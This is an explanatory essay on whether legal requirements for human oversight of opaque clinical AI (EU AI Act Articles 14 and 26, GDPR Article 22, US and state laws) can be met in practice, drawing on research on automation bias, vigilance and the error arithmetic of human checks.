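# Can Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Be Met When Clinical AI Is Opaque?

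## Opaque clinical models and how a human check can help or harm

Human oversight of clinical AI means that a person is responsible for checking, overriding or stopping a computer model used in medical care. Several laws, including the EU's AI Act, require it. This requirement is hardest to interpret when the model is opaque, meaning that its users, and often its makers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The overseer must then judge an output without seeing how the model produced it.

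A fairly ordinary example is Annalise Enterprise, a product from the Sydney company Harrison-AI Medical that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared on 3 March 2026. It searches CT scans of the head for acute infarct, the death of brain tissue after its blood supply fails. It uses a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns visual patterns from examples, trained on more than 200,000 brain scans that radiologists had labelled. When the network detects signs of an infarct, the software sends a notification and moves the scan up the reading queue, but it never moves a scan down.

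A radiologist who opens a scan after a notification knows that the result was positive, but not where or why. According to the clearance summary, the device is "not intended to direct attention to specific portions of an image". At one of its settings, the software misses about 11 of every 100 scans that show an infarct and flags about 16 of every 100 that do not. A stricter setting lowers the false flags to about 9 and raises the misses to about 14. Because true and false flags look the same, the radiologist can tell them apart only by reading the scan.

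Triage software gives so little information partly because of regulation. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines this class of software as providing no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification. If a company added a marked region of the image to the flag, its software would no longer belong to the class.

Image readers of this kind make up most of the clinical AI that regulators have examined. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 imaging tools on the FDA's list, nearly 80% of the devices listed. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counted about 1,450 devices of all types by June 2026. The imaging tools' outputs range from a bare flag to a measurement or a suggested diagnosis. The overseer can usually look at the image again.

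Clinicians cannot directly check a risk score for a single patient. The software takes entries from the patient's record, such as age, blood results and vital signs, and returns the probability of an event such as sepsis within the next few hours. A clinician who doubts the score has to make their own estimate from the same record, and a score of 30% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient. Clinicians can check the output only once someone sets a threshold above which the software raises an alarm.

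Language models, the newest group, draft notes and letters or advise on diagnosis and treatment. Their fluent text may contain dozens of claims, and an error may be in one clause of an otherwise sound letter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI as of June 2026, though in March it had given a "breakthrough" designation to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The FDA's list doesn't cover everything clinicians use, because US law excludes administrative software and some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device.

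### Where opacity comes from

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that a company keeps secret, which are separate problems with different remedies.

Deep neural networks are usually opaque because they are complex, passing an input through many layers of calculation. Rudin argues that developers often gain nothing from this complexity, because simple models tend to perform about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful items such as test results or past diagnoses. In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret a model exposed faults in the data and led to larger improvements. The argument is stronger for models that produce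 risk scores than for models that read images. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

Trade secrecy can make even a simple model opaque. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. A physician can face the same problem if a secret infection score comes back high for a patient who has just started a steroid, which raises the white cell count. Without knowing whether the score already accounts for steroids, the physician cannot tell whether to discount it. Publishing the formula would solve this problem.

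Publishing a model's details would do much less to give clinicians a reason they could follow. Suppose a provider, the AI Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, released every number inside a stroke network. A computer could then print out each multiplication that led to a flag, but the printout would contain nothing like a colleague's remark that the boundary between grey and white matter has vanished. The network may depend on faint patterns across thousands of pixels for which medicine has no word. Heat maps, which colour the areas that weighed most in an output, do not supply the missing reason. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, explains that the map does not show what about the coloured area mattered, and that clinicians are likely to fill in whatever they themselves find important there. Rudin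 gives an extreme example from ordinary photographs, in which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

Some writers think clinicians can still use an opaque output despite these problems. Doctors prescribe some drugs even though nobody knows how they work, because randomised trials have shown that they help. On what Holm calls the Validation View, a model that passes equally strict tests deserves the same acceptance. Holm allows that validated accuracy may be enough for some decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient make together. If an opaque model ranks the removal of both breasts above every other treatment for a patient with cancer, and the doctor can add only that the model is accurate, that contributes little to their discussion of what to do.

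For an overseer, the comparison with drugs fails for a different reason. A validation study measures how often a model errs, but the overseer has to identify which outputs are wrong, and a published error rate of 5% doesn't help with that.

### Approving, supervising and auditing

An overseer's options for dealing with a wrong output depend on whether it can take effect without them. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a causal test that amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the output then has no effect, and a switch if it takes effect unless the person prevents or changes it. An older scale of automation levels treats a computer that acts once a human approves and one that acts unless a human vetoes in time as neighbouring steps, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between them.

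A human check is a gate if a clinician must approve each output before it counts. The clinician may approve by reflex, so a gate doesn't guarantee that anyone examined the output. The recorded approval is a sign-off, regardless of how much the clinician checked. A human check is a switch if the system keeps running unless someone intervenes, as when a nurse watches a ward monitor while an algorithm adjusts an infusion pump. In an audit, a committee reviews past outputs, such as last month's, and can have the settings changed or the model withdrawn, but this comes too late for the patients whose outputs it reviewed.

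One person can hold several of these positions at once. The stroke software reorders the queue without anyone's consent, but there is no diagnosis until a radiologist reads the scan. The radiologist is therefore a gate for the diagnosis and, at most, a switch for the order of work. The deployer (the AI Act's term for the professional user of a system, here usually a hospital) may also ask the same radiologist to sit on the audit committee. A claim that a system "has human oversight" is hard to assess without knowing which output the human oversees and when.

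### Vigilance, automation bias and trust calibration

Research on how people supervise machines began with watchkeeping, long before clinical AI. In 1943 Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test he built around a blank clock face. Volunteers watched the pointer for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice its usual distance. Their attention declined after about 30 minutes.

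In the research that grew out of this work, vigilance means sustained attention to rare signals over a long task. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research on its decline in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth had already found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling clinicians to stay alert may therefore not be enough to secure oversight. The finding applies most directly to supervising a running system, and less directly to reading one scan after another, where a radiologist has something to do in every case.

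Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, applied the finding to industrial control rooms, where engineers had automated the normal running of a plant and left operators to watch for trouble. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log. Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a reviewer can sign off on a decision without checking it.

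Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgement. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition, which describes the use of AI as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". Automation bias differs from a general loss of vigilance, which can occur without any machine advice, and it can affect a rested clinician on the first case of the day. The idea belongs to a line of work that includes Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who distinguished misuse of automation, where people rely on it when they should not, from disuse, where they reject good help.

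In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See trace both failures partly to trust that did not match what the machine could do. They call the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities "calibration", a term they credit to earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

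They also warn that trust is an attitude and reliance a behaviour, and that a person short of time may not use a machine they trust. Since users' behaviour is what affects patients, trust calibration here means how closely a user's reliance on a model matches its reliability, case by case and over time. Trust that is right only on average is a poor substitute, because a radiologist who accepts 95% of the outputs of a model that is right 95% of the time may still be rejecting correct outputs and accepting incorrect ones.

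### The arithmetic of a check

Misuse and disuse turn into errors that one can count. Let $e$ be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. Let $c$, the catch rate, be the share of those wrong outputs that the overseer detects and corrects, and let $f$, the wrongful override rate, be the share of the model's correct outputs that the overseer overturns. Wrong outputs that slip through make up a fraction $e(1-c)$ of all cases. Correct outputs that the overseer spoils make up $(1-e)f$. The final error rate is the sum:

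$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

The model alone has an error rate of $e$. The check therefore improves on the model only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,f$$

that is, only if the overseer removes more errors than he or she adds.

In 1,000 cases, a model with a 5% error rate would produce 50 wrong outputs and 950 correct ones. An overseer who catches 40% of the errors would correct 20 and let 30 through. If the same overseer also overturns 1% of the correct outputs, that adds 9.5 errors, for a total of 39.5. Overturning 3% adds 28.5, for a total of 58.5, which is worse than the 50 errors with no check. The overseer's corrections and added errors cancel out when about 2.1% of the correct outputs are overturned (20 divided by 950).

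| Model error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Errors per 1,000, model alone | Errors per 1,000, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 50 | 39.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 2.1% | 50 | about 50 |
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 50 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.4% | 10 | about 10 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 10 | 15.9 |

The formula counts every caught error as corrected. This is often too optimistic, since a doctor may see that a suggested diagnosis is wrong but replace it with another wrong one. If only four in five caught errors are corrected, the overseer in the example removes 16 errors instead of 20, and the break-even rate of wrongful overrides drops from 2.1% to about 1.7%.

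A high catch rate is little evidence by itself that a human check helps. For example, a clinician working alone on a yes-or-no question might err in 10% of cases, with errors that are independent of the model's. If this clinician always follows their own opinion, the catch rate is 90% and the wrongful override rate is 10%. The clinician then makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, which is twice as many as the model would have made alone and the same number the clinician would have made without it.

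The rate at which overseers catch errors and the rate at which they wrongly change correct outputs need to be measured separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to pick out signals from background noise. In such tasks, an observer who becomes readier to report signals will detect more of them but also raise more false alarms. Likewise, a more suspicious overseer catches more errors but also wrongly changes more correct outputs. Only a better ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs raises the first rate without raising the second.

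Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful, which they seldom are in medicine. If one scan in ten shows an infarct, the stroke software at the first setting above would produce about 11 missed infarcts and 143 false flags per 1,000 scans. A radiologist can dismiss a false flag in minutes, but a missed infarct may delay treatment past the few hours in which it works. The inequality can account for this by weighting errors by their harm. In the example with 3% wrongful overrides, the overseer removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so the check still does more good than harm if the average error removed is at least 1.43 times as harmful as the average error added.

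Checking also takes time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for invoices and similar documents that carries over easily to clinical review: review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. If a review costs a hundredth of the loss from an average error, it must lower the error rate by more than 1 percentage point. The overseer who reduces 50 errors to 39.5 in 1,000 cases lowers the rate by 1.05 points, so the review is only just worthwhile.

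### Why better models are harder to oversee

The last rows of the table show that an overseer who catches 40% of errors and overturns 1% of correct outputs helps a model that errs in 5% of cases but harms one that errs in 1%. The better model leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn wrongly, so the break-even rate of wrongful overrides falls from 2.1% to 0.4%. In general, the check helps only if $c/f$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$. The overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one when the error rate is 5%, and more than 99 times as likely when it is 1%.

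The catch rate is also unlikely to stay constant as errors become rarer. A clinician who approves 50 outputs a day would see two or three wrong ones daily from the weaker model and one every other day from the stronger. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which observers looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The experimenters varied the share of displays that contained one from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, observers reported a smaller share of them, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The overall effect on an overseer therefore depends on which rate falls faster.

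Bainbridge raised a deeper objection. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check that it is working. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear by what standard a human could judge the system's decisions, and Bainbridge called the task impossible. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the same point about AI, since much of AI's appeal is the hope that it will outdo human experts. Operators also lose skills they stop using, and Bainbridge feared that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training because they seldom require human intervention.

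The objection is somewhat too strong for medicine. Bainbridge had in mind computers that weigh more factors, faster and more precisely, than the operator can. A physician often has information that the model lacks, from the examination, the family, or an earlier scan at another hospital. Someone who is less accurate overall can still correct a better performer, provided the two fail on different cases and the less accurate one knows when to intervene. Opacity makes this second condition hard to meet. Bainbridge saw that an operator who must check a computer's decisions in detail needs it to use methods, and work at a pace, that a person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Rudin makes a similar case for interpretable models. With an opaque model, the physician can see that the model's answer differs from their own but gets little help in deciding which is right.

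### Two tests of success

Schlicker and colleagues, who had physicians judge heart sounds with the help of a failing model, suggest that oversight may count as successful if the human and the model together do better than the model alone, or if they do no worse than the human would have done unaided. The inequality above tests the first condition. For the second, let $h$ be the clinician's error rate without the model. The pair meets this condition if $e(1-c) + (1-e)f$ is no greater than $h$.

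The right comparison for a clinician working with a model depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If it could let the model act alone but pays clinicians to approve the outputs, it needs to know whether the clinicians improve on the model. For the stroke software, the sensible comparison is with a radiologist who reads the same scans without flags, since nobody proposes to treat patients on the flag alone.

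It is hard for a clinician overseeing a model to do better than the model alone when the model is accurate, and better than the clinician alone when the model is inaccurate. The clinician in the earlier example errs in 10% of cases unaided and, as overseer, catches 40% of the model's errors and overturns 3% of its correct outputs. If the model errs in 5% of cases, the pair errs in 5.85%, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the model alone. If the model breaks down, perhaps after a software update, and half its outputs are wrong, the pair errs in 31.5% of cases. That is better than the broken model alone but about three times the clinician's unaided error rate. The overseer would have to catch 83% of the model's errors to bring the pair's error rate back to 10%.

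## What the statutes require of the human overseer

None of the laws on human oversight of clinical AI sets a minimum rate at which overseers must catch the AI's errors or a maximum rate at which they may wrongly override it. The EU's AI Act lists what the overseer must be able to do. US federal law exempts some software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis of its advice. Several American states and Italy reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals.

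### Which clinical systems the AI Act covers

The Act's oversight rules apply only to systems it classifies as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It qualifies under product law if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. It also qualifies if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring and border control. Annex III contains little about medicine, but it includes the triage of emergency patients.

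Most clinical AI falls under the product route, because the Medical Device Regulation is one of the product laws it covers. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), classifies AI in devices of Classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk. It excludes AI in most Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, and in devices that a hospital makes for its own use. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so stroke-detection software and a commercial sepsis score would both be high-risk. A sepsis score that a hospital built for its own wards would not be high-risk, at least by this route, though its nurses might find it just as opaque. A language model that only drafts letters may not be a medical device.

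A provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by promising that a clinician will review every output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the draft guidelines human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, places this passage in the part of the draft on Annex III. The result should be the same for medical devices, since neither condition of the product route depends on who reviews the output. The European Commission published the drafts on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

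The Act makes human review relevant to an exception for systems listed in Annex III. A provider may decide that a listed system poses no significant risk if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it, and that no authority checks the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. The exception does not cover systems that are high-risk because of product law.

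### The five abilities in Article 14

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

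Under point (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This wording fits a failing system better than a single wrong output. The stroke software's known miss rate is part of its expected performance, so a single missed infarct is not an anomaly, though a doubling of that rate would be. A radiologist who reads a few dozen scans in a shift would have trouble noticing the change, which shows up only in a count over many patients.

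Point (b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for a human decision, as most clinical AI does.

Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", but it does not oblige the provider to supply any particular tool. Article 13, on transparency, requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". The Act therefore doesn't ban opaque models as such.

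Whether a user can correctly interpret an opaque system's output depends on what "interpret" means. It may be enough for a radiologist to know that a stroke flag signals a possible infarct and that many flags are false. If the radiologist must also know why the network flagged a particular scan, no user of the product can interpret it correctly.

Point (d) covers the decision not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A provider can make this possible with an on-screen button, but the overseer still has to know which outputs to reject.

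Point (e) adds the ability to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping a triage tool is simple, because radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival. For an algorithm that adjusts an infusion pump, the provider has to decide what the pump does when the algorithm stops, because cutting off the drug could harm the patient.

None of these five points requires a clinician to approve an output before it takes effect. Article 14 has such a rule for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It has no equivalent for clinical AI, so a provider can try to comply with either what Baum and Laux call a gate or what they call a switch.

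### What the provider owes and what the hospital owes

Article 14 binds the provider. The provider can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The instructions for use must describe these measures, the accuracy the provider found in testing, and any known circumstances that may affect that accuracy.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", who must also have "the necessary support". The hospital must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. It may organise its own staff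 and resources as it chooses when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

Neither of these two sets of duties clearly covers workload. If the instructions for a chest X-ray product call for a radiologist to check every output, and the hospital gives one radiologist 200 films in a shift, the check may become a formality. The provider cannot set the rota, and Article 26 does not mention time. A court could, but need not, read "necessary support" to include enough time for the task.

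Neither Article places a duty on the clinician personally, unless the clinician is also the deployer, as a doctor in solo practice would be. A clinician's liability for approving a wrong output comes mainly from negligence law.

Article 4 already places a weaker duty on providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level. It originally required them to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, instead requires measures that support the development of AI literacy, without requiring them to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Article 26 demands more of hospitals, since the people they assign must have the necessary competence.

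### Automation bias as a legal term

Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, and automation bias is the only one it names. The reference was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history contains little explanation for it. The European Parliament had referred to experiments in which people trusted AI above their own judgement, but the final recitals omit this. Laux and Ruschemeier find it somewhat arbitrary to name only automation bias, because overseers are prone to other biases too, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm has proved more accurate.

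Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or on only one of the right ones. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, accountability, interface design, workload and the social setting. The provider controls the interface and the instructions. The hospital controls workload, training and working conditions, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading "competence" and "training" in Article 26 to include awareness of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They reason that lawmakers thought the bias important enough to name in Article 14. They call this reading possible and plausible.

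Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires measures that make automation bias less likely. On that reading, a warning in the manual would satisfy point (b) only if it had that effect. Mackworth tried to keep people attentive by urging them and failed, which gives some reason to doubt warnings. But he was studying vigilance, so whether warnings reduce automation bias needs separate evidence.

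Measures against automation bias can go too far. A provider could comply by designing the system to make overseers doubt its outputs, for instance with frequent notices that a result may be unreliable. The hospital and its patients would then suffer the consequences when overseers overturned correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on automation bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human error. That preference is harder to defend in medicine than in some other fields, because when a doctor overturns a correct diagnosis, the patient gains nothing from the mistake being human.

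Enforcing the duty would be difficult. Awareness is an internal state, although courts establish such states when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent. A single decision will rarely show automation bias, because a clinician may accept a wrong output for many reasons. Researchers normally detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a hospital's oversight process this way would usually cost too much for a lawsuit, and they think expert testimony about working conditions is more practical. An expert could examine what the hospital told its overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. If a log showed 60 approvals in ten minutes, it would be hard to argue that anyone had checked the outputs.

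To find bias, a court also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software whose provider counts hiring as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the deployer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but the deployer may still judge the process fair. In medicine, a biopsy or a later scan can often show that an output was wrong, except when the output is a risk score for a single patient.

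### Does "effective" oversight mean a duty of means or of result?

Civil lawyers distinguish a duty of means from a duty of result. A surgeon usually has a duty of means, because they owe proper care but do not promise recovery. A carrier who must deliver a parcel has a duty of result. The AI Act does not use these terms, and its wording gives some support to each interpretation.

Several phrases suggest a duty of means. Oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks, the provider must "enable" the overseer only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and built-in measures depend on technical feasibility. Article 26 sets no requirement for how many errors the hospital's assigned overseers must catch. But Article 14 also calls for systems that people can oversee "effectively", and for overseers who can "properly understand" the system and "correctly interpret" its output.

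Laux and Ruschemeier give most weight to the word "effectively", which they read as making effectiveness the legal standard for the whole Article. They argue that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether a measure to raise awareness has worked. They would treat the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that a provider or deployer had failed in its duty, and would require proportionate measures against the bias itself if awareness alone proves insufficient. Their reading makes the duty considerably stronger, but the problems of proof they describe suggest that few claimants could rely on it.

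Article 14 accepts that oversight may only minimise a risk, so it does not impose a duty to ensure that no error slips through. But the word "effectively" must still mean something. It describes what people *can* do with the system, so the most natural reading is that the provider must ensure that overseers are able to oversee it effectively, but need only make proper efforts regarding the outcome for patients. On that reading, one missed infarct would not show a breach, but a study in which trained radiologists followed the instructions and caught almost none of the software's errors would be strong evidence of one.

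Whether an opaque model can lawfully be sold could depend on how the law is interpreted. Suppose clinicians regularly misread a model's output even with the best interpretation tools available. If the law imposes only a duty of means, the provider has complied by supplying those tools. But if it requires a system that clinicians can in fact interpret correctly, the provider cannot lawfully sell the model, however accurate it is. The fine for breaching Article 14 or Article 26 can reach €15 million or, for most companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

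Official guidance on these questions is still incomplete. The Commission has to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus requires it to cover the deployer's duties under Article 26 as well. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has its own guideline on Article 14. Technical standards will fill in some of the detail, and delays in drafting them are one reason the EU postponed these duties.

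### When the duties begin, and whether devices will keep them

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For systems that are high-risk under Annex III, it postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

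Many products already in use will remain outside the rules after that. The Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the date that counts is the first sale of that type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sold one unit of a stroke-detection product in the EU in July 2028, it could go on selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14, and hospitals using them would have no duty under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, so it may matter a good deal whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

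Until August 2028, the main product law for these systems is the Medical Device Regulation, which has no human oversight duty of its own. It requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking account of users' knowledge and training, and to supply adequate instructions. A confusing alarm screen could breach those rules. But it does not list oversight abilities, as Article 14 does, and it does not require hospitals to appoint a competent overseer for a model.

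Lawmakers may still narrow the AI Act's duties before they take effect. A new provision in the Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where a product law already provides equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Because the Medical Device Regulation has no oversight duty, the Commission would find it hard to justify removing Article 14 on this ground. The provision does not cover Article 26.

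The Commission's proposal COM(2025) 1023, published in December 2025, would go much further. It would move medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, a list of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, not including Articles 14 and 26. The proposal was still pending when the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, which left devices in Section A. The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that proposed changes to the classification of medical software could also change which products need outside assessment, and therefore which are high-risk.

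The omnibus did move machinery to Section B, which gives some idea of what could happen to medical devices. The Commission must now write AI requirements into the machinery law that reflect the part of the AI Act containing Article 14, but Article 26 is not among the provisions to carry over. If lawmakers followed the same pattern for devices, manufacturers would still have to make oversight possible, but hospitals would no longer have to assign competent people to it.

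### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, addresses oversight through the patient's rights. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that the law authorises with suitable safeguards. Solely automated decisions can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

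Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a high-risk system whether or not a clinician decides. A doctor's signature may not be enough to take a hospital outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally makes the final choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 when both provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act.

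A clinic might fill places on a treatment programme by risk score, with a doctor who signs each refusal and has never departed from the score. The signature shows who was formally responsible, but after the SCHUFA ruling a court could still find that the score determined the outcome. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision, so the dispute would probably depend on how often doctors disagreed with the score and what they looked at before signing.

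### The American test of independent review

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 14. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 instead uses a clinician's ability to check advice as a reason to regulate less. It takes decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device if the software meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitors.
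- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Image-reading software fails the first condition, so Annalise Enterprise is a device no matter how easily a radiologist can check it. The last condition matters mainly for risk scores and treatment advice that draw on the patient's record. It concerns what the manufacturer intends the software to enable, and the statute does not require proof that clinicians carry out the review.

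The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, explains the test. It recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language the logic or methods behind the recommendations, the data used to develop the software, and the results of its clinical validation. The guidance does not exclude machine learning. A manufacturer could truthfully write that a neural network trained on a certain number of records produced the score, and report how well the network performed in tests. Like any validation result, this information would do little to help a physician judge a single recommendation.

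In the earlier version, from September 2022, the FDA considered automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on software, more likely when the software offers a single answer instead of a list of options and when users have little time. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions as outside the exemption. The 2026 revision is more lenient about single answers. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the remaining conditions.

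In the United States, an opaque model that fails the independent-review test is legal if its manufacturer satisfies the FDA's device rules. The regulator then examines the model's performance because the clinician cannot examine its reasoning. The AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk devices to have both an outside assessment and a human who can oversee them.

### Laws that reserve the decision for a professional

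Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The reviewer must judge the patient's case, which is possible even if nobody can interpret the model. The software may still influence a reviewer who sees its answer first.

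Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they act within their licence and review all records created with AI, including notes and letters that language models draft. The review must be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Practitioners must also tell patients that they use AI.

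Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from communicating therapeutically with clients. AI may produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. The Act thus forbids some uses outright and requires a gate for others. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000. None of the three state laws sets a minimum review time or a level of accuracy that the reviewer must reach.

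Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, allows AI to support prevention, diagnosis and treatment but always leaves the decision to the medical professional. Patients have a right to know when AI is in use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, counts AI in medical devices as "high-impact" and requires its operators to arrange human management and supervision. Operators must also plan how to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, but only as far as this is technically feasible, so opaque models could still be allowed.

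The table below sets each demand beside the ability that a clinician would need to meet it in practice.

| Legal demand | Who bears the duty | Human ability it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a): understand the system and detect anomalies | Provider | Noticing both wrong outputs and a decline in the model's performance |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b): remain aware of automation bias | Provider | Resisting wrong advice, if awareness is to have any effect |
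| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c): interpret the output correctly | Provider | Knowing what an output means for the patient at hand |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(d): disregard or override the output | Provider | Trusting the model to the right degree, case by case |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(e): intervene or stop the system | Provider | Recognising danger early enough to act |
| AI Act, Article 26(2): assign competent people with authority and support | Deployer | Keeping up the necessary skill, and using authority under normal workload |
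| GDPR, Article 22: no significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions | Organisation that controls the data | Reaching a judgement that can differ from the model's |
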